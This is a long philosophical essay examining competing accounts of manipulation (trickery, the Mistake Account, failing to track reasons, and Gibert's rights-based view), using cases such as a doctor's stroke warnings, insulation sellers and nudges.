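To act manipulatively is to try to make someone fall further short of these ideals than she already does. Iago attacks Othello's beliefs by making him suspect Desdemona, and his emotions by stoking a rage that would make sense only if the suspicion were true. Skinner's students made him want to stand near the door without giving him any reason to. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at work. When she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he brings up her job so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. The threat of layoffs may be real and her worry reasonable, but neither has anything to do with the visit.

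The trickery account easily explains some cases that the hidden influence account could not. Adams, who drank in front of a recovering alcoholic, made no secret of his aim, but he was trying to make her want something against her own judgment. Noggle counts temptation as manipulation for this reason, and gives the example of Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. Because trying to trick someone is enough for manipulation, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride acts manipulatively even if the customer sees through him.

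Claudia Mills proposed a narrower version in 1995. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". This fits the insulation salesman, since a saving of £595 a year would be an excellent reason if it were real. But Skinner's students did not offer him any reasons. Noggle thinks such cases are frustrating partly because the manipulator has stopped using reasons altogether.

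Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition keeps Noggle's three levers but adds that the target must fall short "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways likely to be against her interest on this occasion. Suppose a coach convinces a nervous runner that she is slightly faster than she is. Noggle would call this manipulation, but Barnhill might not if a little overconfidence usually helps people on race day. Her definition also requires the target to actually fall short, so the car salesman whose customer sees through him has only attempted manipulation.

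### Two warnings about a stroke

The defender can use the idea of an ideal to answer the ubiquity objection in a new way. Suppose a doctor can offer two patients the same drug, which halves the risk of a stroke over the next ten years but gives one patient in 1,000 a serious bleed. Without the drug, Arthur's risk of a stroke is 1 in 5 and Brian's is 1 in 10,000. Neither man likes taking tablets. The doctor tells each of them, truthfully and in the same low voice, about a former patient who has been unable to say his daughter's name since his stroke. Both men are frightened and agree to take the drug.

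| | Arthur | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a stroke without the drug | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk of a stroke with the drug | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Number of such patients who must take the drug to prevent one stroke | 10 | 20,000 |
| Serious bleeds to expect among that number | 0.01 | 20 |

Arthur had been shrugging off a serious danger. The story gives him no information about his own risk, but it gets him to take that risk as seriously as it deserves. Brian's fear is wildly disproportionate, and it leads him to accept a drug that is far more likely to harm him than to help him. If the doctor knows all this, on Noggle's account she manipulates Brian but not Arthur, although she uses the same words with both. In a similar example of Noggle's, someone vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this non-rational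 moral persuasion and does not consider it manipulative.

The purity argument rests on the false assumption that any influence other than persuasion and coercion must be manipulation. On the trickery account, an influence can be non-rational and still bring someone closer to the ideal, as when a therapist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what he already believes he has reason to do. For the same reason, Noggle thinks nobody could list techniques that are always manipulative. Even the story told to Arthur could have been manipulative if he had already been lying awake for weeks imagining strokes, because it might then have pushed his fear well past what a 1 in 5 risk warrants.

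Cohen grants that allowing for innocent non-rational influence is an advantage over theories that condemn whatever bypasses reason, but he thinks the ideals are too high. The interview suit gives the panel too good an impression of the candidate, yet Noggle doubts that wearing it is manipulation. Noggle does think that placing salad at eye level is manipulative, because a dish's position is irrelevant to whether anyone should eat it. Cohen thinks the customer who takes the salad shows no greater failing than the panel, and may not be failing at all, since people with limited attention have to rely on what is in front of them, and looking for a slightly nicer lunch could use up most of the lunch break. He concludes that we have to replace the ideals with norms that people find acceptable, which vary with custom and context.

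The suit example does not require this. When every candidate wears a suit, the panel learns little from it, and a good candidate in gardening trousers would seem worse than he is. Custom has changed what clothes are evidence of, but the panel's beliefs should still fit the evidence. Cohen seems right about the salad, at least for a customer who was happy to eat anything. Noggle could accept that verdict without giving up his account, and less of everyday life would then count as manipulation.

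The example also shows how the account handles vagueness. Suppose a third patient's risk is 1 in 500. If 1,000 people like him take the drug, it should prevent one stroke and cause one serious bleed. If the story frightens him into taking it, whether his fear is excessive depends partly on how bad each outcome would be for him. Even someone who knew this could not say exactly how much fear a risk of 1 in 500 deserves. *Manipulative Actions* admits that there are no settled criteria for such judgments, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. But we can explain why this case is unclear and Brian's is not. The third patient's likely gains and losses are nearly equal, while for people like Brian the drug causes 20 bleeds for every stroke it prevents. Someone who thinks "manipulative" only expresses dislike would have to explain why the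 dislike varies with the drug's risks and benefits.

In practice, people are often uncertain for a different reason: they cannot read minds. To know whether the doctor manipulated Brian, we need to know how frightened she thinks he ought to be, how frightened she thinks he already is, and what effect she expects her story to have. Noggle thinks this makes manipulation poorly suited to blame and punishment, and that we would do better to encourage people to examine their own intentions. A regulator would find that discouraging, although the doctor herself may know whether she manipulated Brian.

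### Whose standard counts?

So far the doctor has known the true figures. Suppose instead that she mixes up the two charts. She then believes that Brian is in great danger and tells him the story to make him see it. Or she believes that Arthur's risk is tiny and tries to terrify him anyway, perhaps because the manufacturer pays her for each prescription. Whether she manipulates either man depends on whether the standard is how frightened she thinks he should be or how frightened he should actually be.

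| She believes the risk is | The risk really is | Verdict by her standard | Verdict by an objective standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Small | Small | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Large | Small | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Small | Large | Manipulation | Not manipulation |

Noggle chooses the influencer's standard for two reasons. First, he thinks manipulation should work like lying. You lie if you assert something you disbelieve, even if it turns out to be true, but an honest mistake is not a lie. Second, a rule against manipulation is useless to people who cannot tell whether they are breaking it. The doctor knows what she thinks Brian should feel, but she may not know what he really should feel. She may know even less about what he considers ideal, so Noggle also rejects the target's standard. Jason Hanna and others prefer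 an objective standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent.

Noggle's choice has the awkward consequence that sincere people do not manipulate. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes a television preacher who has become quite wealthy. For ten years she has warned that the world may end any day, and she sells emergency rations, shelters and weapons on the same programme. If she believes every word, then on Noggle's view she does not manipulate her viewers, however much she frightens them. Noggle accepts this kind of result. He says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though his conduct may be even worse than that of a manipulator who only pretends to be a racist. He says the same of a child who sulks because she honestly thinks her wishes matter more than other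 people's, and of an advertiser who believes his own advertisements. He compares such people to a man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat, and who is therefore not lying.

However, a fanatic avoids manipulating people only if he is sincere about his methods as well as his message. A preacher who believes in the coming catastrophe might still pay an actor to rise from a wheelchair so that people will listen. He knows that the healing is fake, so he is trying to give his audience a false belief, even if he hopes it will lead them to a true one. Noggle allows for manipulation of this kind, in which someone puts a person into a faulty state to move her to a better one.

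Ordinary guilt trips are a harder case for Noggle's account. Mike, who told Janice that her parents would be sick with fear if she went to New York, thought she should feel extremely guilty. By his own standard he was correcting her feelings, so the account implies that he did not manipulate her. But people who make others feel guilty often believe they are owed an apology, and it would be strange if believing themselves in the right reliably meant that they were not manipulating anyone.

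Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that a view like Noggle's must take into account whether the influencer's beliefs about the target are valid. Such a view leaves unclear whether the influencer must have tried to put herself in the target's place, and Werner proposes requiring her to identify with the target. This requirement gives sensible verdicts on several cases. The doctor who mixed up the charts has thought about what Brian has reason to fear, so her error is still honest. Mike may never have asked himself how the trip looks to a grown woman who has planned it for months, in which case he fails the requirement. But the requirement would not catch every manipulator. A devout preacher may imagine herself very thoroughly in her viewers' place and conclude that she would want somebody to terrify her.

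Dunstan also extends the account to cover what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. This would cover a preacher who has never wondered whether the world is ending, since the shelters sell well either way. It would also help with a company that tests fifty versions of an advertisement and keeps the one that sells most. Possibly nobody at the company has an opinion about how its customers ought to feel, and then the influencer's standard cannot be used to judge the advertisement, just as it cannot be used to judge a system that has no beliefs.

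Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, thinks cases like these reveal a deeper error. On the trickery account, manipulators aim to make people fall short of a norm, but in Klenk's view most manipulators only want a result. A cafeteria manager who moves the salad wants students to eat more of it, and if they choose it for poor reasons, that is a side effect. The important fact for Klenk is that the manager did not choose his method because it would reveal reasons to the students.

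This is more convincing about the cafeteria than about Brian. The doctor knows that a proportionate fear would not get Brian to take the drug, so his excessive fear is her means of persuading him. She doesn't want him to be irrational for its own sake, but people intend their means as well as their ends. So the trickery account can still explain what distinguishes a deliberate manipulator, though it may need supplementing to cover a careless one.

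The choice of standard matters a lot for accusing the preacher or Mike, but less for the dispute with the sceptic. The two standards differ only when the influencer is wrong about the facts or about what someone ought to feel. By both standards, a doctor who knows the figures manipulates Brian and does not manipulate Arthur. People already manage a similar split in everyday language, since "lied" depends on what the speaker believed and "misled" on what happened to the listener. Noggle allows for this split by defining what it is to act manipulatively, which leaves open whether someone who ends up with a groundless fear has *been manipulated*.

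### Manipulation that leaves nobody worse informed

Some critics describe manipulators whose targets don't seem to make any mistake. In one of Cohen's examples, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, which would benefit Daphne greatly, instead of option A. Gabby is indifferent between the two. Daphne first gives her reasonable arguments for B, waits until Gabby is used to it, then argues her into C and finally into D. Each argument is sound enough and Gabby has no reason to regret the outcome, but Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her.

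If so, the reason may be that Daphne left something out. Noggle's ideal for belief includes attending to everything relevant, and he considers a charity manipulative if it fails to mention that most donations go to salaries and other overheads. Gabby might have listened differently if she had known how much her friend stood to gain. If she would not have cared, it is harder to see what she could complain about.

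Cohen also imagines a beggar who studies passers-by until he spots a family likely to give, follows them to an expensive chocolate shop, and approaches the father at the counter. The father usually gives to organisations, but with his children beside him, his wallet open and a hungry man in front of him, he gives to the beggar. He acts on his own values. Noggle's account implies that the beggar does not manipulate him, because the contrast between the chocolates and the hunger draws the father's attention to something he himself thinks important. Anyone who disagrees is probably responding to the beggar's cunning. That may be a good reason to dislike the beggar, but the father is in much the same position as Arthur.

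Another of Cohen's cases comes from Freud, who described patients transferring their childhood love for a parent to their therapist. If a therapist covertly encourages this to uncover what the patient is hiding, Cohen says, he manipulates her even though she ends up thinking and feeling as she has reason to. Noggle's account can also count this as manipulation, because the patient's love for the therapist is misplaced while it lasts. Inducing that love is manipulative even if she can't recover without it.

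Klenk describes two politicians and considers both manipulators. The first makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, whose angry protests then annoy undecided voters and help him win. The opponents' anger is reasonable, so he does not seem to have made their emotions fall short of any ideal. The second wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it.

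In the first case, the opponents' mistake may be how they act on their anger. If they know that protesting will help him and do it anyway, they act against their own judgment, and if they don't know, they have missed the most relevant fact. In the second case, the voters are right about the environment but probably wrong about the candidate, because people who campaign for a cause usually give the impression that they will act on it. Klenk anticipates a reply that appeals to the candidate's insincerity, and objects that this reply replaces a norm for the voters with a norm for the politician. But a false belief about what she will do in office is a failing in the voters' beliefs. If she has promised nothing and intends to pass the laws she argued for, because they are popular, the voters have lost very little, and it is not obvious that she has manipulated them.

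### Nagging, peer pressure and weakness of will

Pressure is harder to explain as trickery. A daughter who nags for a phone gives her mother no false beliefs. In Dunstan's example of peer pressure, Sarah is trying to drink less, but her friend Percy buys her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she tries to refuse. Klenk imagines a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. All three targets may understand their situation perfectly, and the wife may have good reason to fear for her husband.

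Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not explain why one word covers both. His 2025 book therefore offers a broader theory, the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Manipulative pressure works because the target acts akratically, or against her own judgment about what is best.

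Suppose the mother would pay £200 to keep the phone out of her daughter's hands for another year, and £20 to avoid a row tonight. If saying no would only lead to a row tonight, she should say no, since giving in would lose her something worth £200 to her to save £20. If she gives in anyway, because the row is happening now and the harm from the phone lies in the future, she makes a mistake, and her daughter's nagging works by causing that mistake.

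Now suppose that the rows would go on all year, and that she would pay £300 to avoid them. Her daughter has made refusing worse than giving in, so giving in is no mistake. On Noggle's theory, this is not manipulative pressure, because manipulative pressure succeeds only when the target picks the worse option. But the daughter has nagged more than before, and most people would still call her manipulative.

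Cohen, whose book also appeared in 2025, makes this objection to an earlier version of Noggle's argument. He uses Barnhill's example of a couple discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. The parent who wants to go calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" and the children cheer. The other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. That parent understands exactly what has happened and chooses sensibly, but the case still looks like a clear one of manipulation.

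The same objection applies to the doctor who intimidates her patient. If she is the only doctor within thirty miles and the drug is mild, he may be right to take it in order to keep her goodwill. The Mistake Account then implies that she did not manipulate him.

Noggle could reply that these people have changed the target's situation and left her mind alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this distinction with a case from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist is not fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him anyway. The man tricked the officer and outmanoeuvred the psychiatrist, and perhaps the Mistake Account need only explain the officer's case. However, the entry says that it seems correct to call the psychiatrist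 manipulated, and that nobody has yet explained the distinction well. The distinction is especially hard to apply to the intimidating doctor, who changes her patient's situation only by letting him see how she will feel.

Cohen's other cases against the Mistake Account are less damaging. In one, you are dithering between two options, and a friend knows you will eventually choose the first, which is better for you. He badgers you until you shout that you will take it. Cohen is right that you have made no mistake, but many people would call the friend a pest rather than a manipulator. Cohen also argues that giving way to pressure is often healthy, since a person who never yielded would be impossible to live with and would ignore what others can see and she can't. But yielding can be healthy in general and still be a mistake in a particular case, just as it is healthy to trust people in general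 but a mistake to trust a swindler. Sarah's willingness to please her friends may be a virtue, but it leads her into a mistake when Percy buys the drinks.

The Mistake Account explains Sarah's case and part of the mother's, but it does not cover pressure that makes giving in the sensible choice. For those cases, a defender needs to say how the doctor's displeasure differs from both a threat and an honest statement that she would be disappointed.

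### What Noggle and Cohen say about the boundary

The *Journal of Practical Ethics* page *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists a new article by each man, one on the Mistake Account and one on the moral status of manipulation. The two men disagree less about the boundary than one might expect. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle claimed that our intuitions distinguish "fairly sharply" between playing on someone's emotions and sincerely appealing to her sympathy, and he presented the intention to lead people astray as the principle behind this distinction. Thirty years later, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that the concept is probably so fuzzy that a very broad, morally neutral definition would not be clearly incorrect. He still thinks such a definition misses the criticism people usually intend by the word.

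Cohen, who treats manipulation as a cluster concept, thinks the point where influence becomes manipulative depends on the relationship, the occasion and the personalities involved. Someone who talks a friend into dropping her work for an adventure may be leading her astray or doing her good, and we can't use a definition to decide which. Cohen's point about the friend is fair, but a standard could still settle Brian's case. The two philosophers differ over whether one feature explains the clear cases.

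They differ more about why manipulation is bad. On the Mistake Account, it is bad because mistakes are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Cohen's doubt that mistakes are bad in the right way, and adds that people often experience manipulation as a violation. A misprinted timetable also causes mistakes, but a passenger who misses his train because of it does not feel violated by the printer. Noggle's 1996 account explains this better. People have the goals of believing what is true, reasoning from what is relevant and acting on the result simply because they are rational agents. Someone who sets out to make another person fail at these goals treats her as less than a person, whereas the printer had no such aim. This explains what Brian could hold against his doctor even if the drug never harmed him, but only if the doctor knew that his fear was excessive.

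## Manipulation as influence that ignores or distorts reasons

Brian's doctor made him reason badly by frightening him. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes a politician whose targets reason fairly well. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he keeps invoking Scripture while he argues for his policies. Privately he is very sceptical about God and the Bible. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones manipulates the people whose votes he wins this way. Yet Jones relies on their ability to reason, since they have to notice the references, infer that he is like them, and count that as a reason to support him.

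Gorin rejects the widespread view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's capacity to reason. Manipulation does bypass it in a story by Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a colleague into loving work, and her own judgment plays no part in the change. But if bypassing means this, very little manipulation outside science fiction involves it, and Jones's speeches certainly don't. So a defender of the distinction can't tell persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the target was reasoning.

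### What it might mean to subvert reason

One could answer that Jones *subverts* the voters' reasoning, because he wants them to vote in a way they probably wouldn't if they knew more about him. Gorin tries out several meanings of "subvert".

Subverting someone's reasoning could mean putting her in a state of mind in which she can't reason properly. Suppose a friend has grudgingly agreed to see a play with you. Halfway to the theatre, he stirs up your compulsion to check the stove, and you turn back. But some manipulators only exploit a flaw that already exists. Dr Rasmussin's patient, Ms Jackson, is ninety, and he judges that she has at most six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for a minor ailment because she doesn't consider any treatment futile if it might improve her health. He thinks a younger or healthier patient should have it and has already decided not to give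 it to her. To avoid hurting her, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive it. She "refuses" the treatment and continues to think well of him. If he had said that 90% survive, she would have kept demanding it.

Perhaps subverting her reasoning means keeping it from serving her own ends. That covers Ms Jackson, but not James, who stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes in God and has concluded after long reflection that without God he would have no reason to live. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over and kills himself. Given what Jacques believed, his reasoning worked as it should. The case also doesn't fit Claudia Mills's definition, which requires the manipulator to offer a bad reason disguised as a good one, because James exploited a bad reason that Jacques had already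 accepted.

We could cover James by saying that reasoning is supposed to guide people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. Gorin thinks this is an improvement, but he gives two examples in which someone manipulates people into doing what they have good reason to do. In one, an adviser plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. He spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about global warming. She adopts the most popular positions on everything else, argues for them persuasively, wins, and pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular positions were also the right ones.

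Neither example is as clear-cut as Gorin needs. He says you had no reason to distrust the adviser, because the lie never came. But you spent two months trusting someone who was planning to betray that trust, and you would surely have wanted to know. Noggle, who counts attempted trickery as manipulation, can treat the good advice as preparation for a fraud. He can also say that Green's voters overlooked what she would do first in office. Still, we can't discover what was wrong with the adviser or Green just by checking their arguments, so we have to ask why they chose those arguments.

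### Three accounts of what manipulators do with reasons

Mills wrote that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers", and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will also give good reasons whenever those work best. In a 2018 chapter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". An influence tracks reasons when its use depends on whether the target has reason to respond as the influencer wants.

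Massimo Renzo and Michael Klenk have proposed accounts in the same spirit, but they ask for different things.

| | What the influencer must do | What must be true of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gorin | Deliberately use an influence that does not track reasons | Nothing in particular: she may reason well and choose well |
| Renzo | Intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short | Her capacity to respond to reasons is intact, and the influencer exploits it to get her to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason |
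| Klenk | Try to make her do, think or feel something by some method, while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons she has for it | Nothing: the account says what it is to act manipulatively |

Renzo sets the strictest requirement for the manipulator, who must intend the interference. Klenk sets the weakest, which is that the manipulator thinks, not necessarily consciously, something like "I would have chosen this method even if it did not show you your reasons". He discusses the target separately in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, where he argues that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice.

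All three accounts classify Adams correctly, because the recovering alcoholic he plied with drinks had excellent reason to refuse them. The case of the doctor who intimidates her patient is harder. If the drug would do the patient good but he takes it to please her, Renzo can say that the patient does the right thing for the wrong reason. But if there is no other doctor nearby, keeping her goodwill is also a good reason to take it. Klenk can say that the doctor didn't care whether the patient learned anything about the drug from her displeasure. Yet he did learn one reason for taking it, namely that refusing would upset her.

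To get the right verdict, these accounts have to set aside reasons that the influencer manufactures to get her way, as Mitchell and Douglas do with threats. A doctor manufactures no reason if she would be disappointed anyway and mentions it because the patient might want to know. If she feigns displeasure because it works, she does manufacture a reason, though a milder one than a threat to stop treating him.

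### Two people selling insulation

A smoke alarm tracks fires because it would have stayed silent if there had been no fire, but a clock that strikes every hour doesn't track fires, even if it happens to wake a family in time to escape one. We can similarly ask whether an influencer would still have used the same method if the target had no reason to comply.

Suppose two people sell loft insulation on a street of 100 houses, 40 of which have bare lofts. Vera uses whichever pitch has sold best in the past. According to her employer's records, that is "Most people on this street have had their lofts done", which is true. She uses it at every door and sells to half the owners, many of whom have no idea what is in their lofts. Twenty of her buyers needed insulation, and the other 30 now have a second layer they didn't need. Will chooses pitches that fit the customer. He looks in the loft first,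 leaves if it is already insulated, and otherwise tells the owner what she would save. He sells to half the owners he pitches to, which makes 20 sales.

A pensioner with an uninsulated loft might buy from either of them and be glad of it. But if the loft had already been full of insulation, Vera would still have used her line on the pensioner, while Will would have left without selling anything. On this test, only Will's influence tracks reasons.

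The test gets harder to apply if we change what Vera says. Suppose the records show that the best pitch to owners of bare lofts is the exact saving of £100 a year. Vera now says the same true sentence as Will, and she wouldn't say it to someone whose loft was insulated, because it doesn't sell there. She passes if her method is to say that sentence, but fails if her method is to say whatever has sold best, because at the other houses she goes back to the line about the neighbours. It makes more sense to judge her whole way of choosing what to say, since the accounts are about why someone uses an influence. But then Vera acts manipulatively towards a customer even though she has given them a true, relevant reason and, by Mitchell and Douglas's conditions, may well have persuaded them.

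The hidden influence account had the same trouble with the friends who shared accurate articles about calories. Klenk's definition allows a better answer because it leaves open whether the target of manipulative action has *been manipulated*. We can say that Vera sells in a manipulative way but that the pensioner, who bought for a good reason, has not been manipulated. Gorin would disagree, since he says that a good choice made on the false friend's sensible advice is at least partly the product of manipulation. That seems to merge two complaints. The pensioner has no complaint about her reason for buying, though she might object that she was told the truth only because it helped make the sale.

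Vera's employer could also change what counts as a success. If the records included only sales that customers still thought worthwhile after a winter of heating bills, the line about the neighbours would drop down the list. Vera's choices would then begin to track reasons, even if she cared no more about reasons than before, and so would the choices of a program trained on those records.

Will can pass the test and still behave badly. Suppose he calls only at houses with bare lofts, but once inside he tells each owner that her grandchildren must dread visiting such a cold house. He wouldn't say this to an owner who didn't need insulation, so his influence depends on whether she has a reason to buy. But his remark doesn't show her that reason. Under Klenk's definition, we ask instead whether the influencer would have used this method even if it revealed no reasons to the target. Klenk applies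 this to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders called "Mindful Moments". On his view, the reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to keep people using the app even if they revealed no reasons, but not if the designers chose them because they show users reasons to be mindful. Will cares whether the owner has a reason to buy, but not whether he helps her see it. Klenk says the same is often true of parents and well-meaning designers of nudges.

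### Responding to reasons without thinking

A woman steps off the kerb in front of an oncoming bus, a stranger shouts, and she jumps back before she has understood a word. Nobody would call the stranger a manipulator. Her response is fast, frightened and automatic, but it is also a response to an excellent reason, since he wouldn't have shouted if the bus weren't coming.

The example suggests a reply to the purity argument. On the present accounts, an influence is judged by whether it depends on reasons or helps people respond to them, and quick or emotional influences can do both. A doctor's reassuring voice passes this test if she would have sounded grave about a more dangerous drug. The accounts also suggest a possible reply to the inevitability argument. Douglas asked for a morally relevant difference between the influence a designer introduces and the influence it replaces. One candidate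 is what the designer's choice depends on. Habit sets the order of a doctor's figures without regard to anything, but a doctor who chooses the order can base it on what would help the patient decide or on her need to fill gaps in her operating list.

Neil Levy goes further in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink: Nudging Is Giving Reasons* (2019). While both sides in the debate over nudges usually assume that nudges bypass reasoning, Levy argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to psychological mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. For example, if a pension scheme enrols its members in a particular fund unless they choose another, a new employee can take this as a sign that someone competent thinks the fund suitable for most people. Even if she does so without reflection, she is responding to evidence. Similarly, a patient who hears that 90% survive an operation might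 gather that his doctor thinks well of it. Klenk makes a related point against Sunstein's definition, observing that we often have good reasons for thoughts, feelings and actions that involve no deliberation.

This removes a great deal of everyday influence from the sceptic's list, but it may remove too much, because a mechanism that usually responds to reasons can also respond when there are none. The ticked boxes on the advance directives still influenced people after a warning made clear that the ticks were not advice. Similarly, a guest who hurries to book because a hotel website warns "Only two rooms left!" is responding to a reason if the warning is true. If the hotel is half empty, she feels the same urgency but has no reason to hurry. Levy's argument therefore helps a nudge only where the cue is good evidence, and the test also requires the designer to have used the cue because it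 was good evidence.

An influence that tracks reasons has to be sensitive to how strong they are, and Adams's influence on Wilson was not. A critic might object that he too presented a reason, since drinking does have the pleasures he described to her. But that reason was trivial compared with her reasons not to drink, and he would have described the pleasures however much she stood to lose.

### Suits, cologne and careless sellers

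The opposite worry is that these accounts imply that manipulation is almost everywhere. A man who wears cologne on a date would have worn it no matter how unsuitable a partner he was. A hopeless job candidate wears a good suit to the interview, just as a promising one does. Both the man and the hopeless candidate count as manipulators on these accounts, though few people would call them that.

Klenk accepts that his account covers many economic transactions, because sellers often don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. It may also cover some coercion, as manipulation with something added, such as force. He doesn't regard this as a problem, because he uses "manipulation" neutrally and denies that everything manipulative is objectionable all things considered.

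That protects the definition but doesn't answer the usefulness argument. The defender still has to explain why the distinction matters if most shopkeepers manipulate their customers and this is no mark against them. Vera's 30 useless sales suggest a reason. When someone doesn't care whether her methods reveal reasons, her targets get what they have reason to want only through luck or someone else's care. That is a reason to check on her, even if nobody has been harmed yet. It is a weak reason when little is at stake and the other person can easily judge for herself. For example, the interview panel will question the candidate for an hour, and the woman on the date will hear a good deal about the man with the cologne before she has to decide anything.

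Renzo's narrower account deals with the suit more directly, because the candidate only wants to look his best and doesn't intend the panel to choose badly. But the account may be too narrow to count Vera as manipulative. She never thinks about buyers' reasons, and she isn't trying to make anyone buy a useless second layer or buy for the wrong reason. Defenders could say that Renzo's condition describes the clearest and worst cases, and that carelessness is a lesser fault that shades into them. This fits Marcia Baron's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, that manipulation can combine the aim of getting someone to do what one wants with recklessness about how.

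### Which reasons count?

Whether an influence tracks reasons depends on which reasons we mean. They might be the reasons a person accepts, given her beliefs and values, or the reasons she objectively has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question of which reasons to use as an open problem for the whole family of accounts, and lists several other kinds.

Gorin's examples show why it is hard to choose between accepted and objective reasons. James gave Jacques arguments that bore directly on what Jacques himself regarded as a reason to die, so if accepted reasons are the ones that count, James helped him respond to his reasons. Objective reasons give a better verdict here, because losing his faith didn't really make Jacques's life worthless. In Ms Jackson's case, accepted reasons give the better verdict. Suppose fairness gives her decisive reason to leave the treatment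 to a younger patient. Dr Rasmussin then steered her towards what she objectively had most reason to do, and he wouldn't have done so if the treatment had promised her ten good years. His influence therefore tracked her objective reasons, and only the reasons she accepted count against him.

Renzo's clause about doing the right thing for the wrong reason helps here. Even if Ms Jackson ought to have given up the treatment, she did so because of how her doctor worded a statistic, not for the sake of the younger patient, whom she had never heard of. So we can count objective reasons and still conclude that both men manipulated, as long as we also ask whether the target responded to those reasons. By that standard, Dr Rasmussin should have told her about the younger patient, even if it made her angry with him.

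Observers who appeal to objective reasons may mistake their own preferences for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dispute over *Phishing for Phools* (2015), in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call various marketing practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred manipulation from purchases they thought irrational, and that this showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. If she is right, they should have asked how the sellers chose their methods, because without that information a purchase that looks foolish to an economist is poor evidence of manipulation.

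The sceptic might object that the whole account now depends on a theory of reasons that nobody has. That is partly true for disputed cases such as Ms Jackson's, but accepted and objective reasons coincide for Vera's customers and for Wilson. The 30 owners who bought a second layer from Vera wanted lower heating bills and didn't get them, and Wilson wanted to stay sober.

### Gibert's argument from other rights

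Even if we can tell which influences ignore or distort reasons, that might not be what makes them wrong. Sophie Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) argues against what she calls the Reasoning View, on which wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. Her own Reductive View traces the wrong to other rights, which are rights against interference by other people rather than rights against being made to reason badly.

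Parmer sets out the cases on which her argument relies. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that after seeing their prices he will pay more for sweaters and ties. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, to provoke him into risky shots. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. From these cases Gibert argues roughly as follows:

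1. In each case, someone makes another person's reasoning worse.
2. If that were wrong in itself, there would be at least some moral objection to each of these acts.
3. There is no moral objection to them, because they infringe none of the target's other rights.
4. So making someone's reasoning worse is not what makes manipulation wrong.

Parmer defends the claim that manipulation is wrong by default, which is close to Baron's presumption against it. Gibert points out that nobody owes a hostage taker an apology for manipulating him. Parmer answers that the same is true of locking him up, even though locking people up is certainly wrong by default. The hostage taker forfeited his claim not to be manipulated or locked up when he took hostages.

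Parmer also doubts that the other cases are as innocent as they look. American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury, and the American Bar Association requires candour from lawyers in court. Referees can penalise rugby players for faking injuries. Some writers on negotiation think the parties shouldn't bluff or mislead each other at all. These examples don't prove that the lawyer or the basketball player acts wrongly, but they make Gibert's third premise less secure than an appeal to intuition suggests.

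Even if the tactics are permissible, a convention may explain why. Boxers may knock each other out, but that doesn't show that knocking people out is generally fine. By entering the ring, they give up a claim they would otherwise have, for the sake of the sport. Gibert objects that people who negotiate can't have given up a claim against having their reasoning made worse, because some ways of making it worse remain wrong. You may flatter the man across the table, but you may not dig up sensitive information to make him too ashamed to bargain well. Parmer replies that giving up one claim usually leaves others in place. If I let you into my house, I can't complain of trespass, but I can still complain if you break the door. Likewise, the ashamed man has given up his complaint of manipulation but can still object that you violated his privacy.

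This reply seems right about boxing and negotiation. It fits the shop less well, although Parmer means it to cover sales too. A man looking for a sweater has not obviously agreed to a contest with the saleswoman. If he learned why she had walked him past the suits, he might feel that she had taken a small liberty. If so, the case supports the view that manipulation is wrong by default, independently of conventions.

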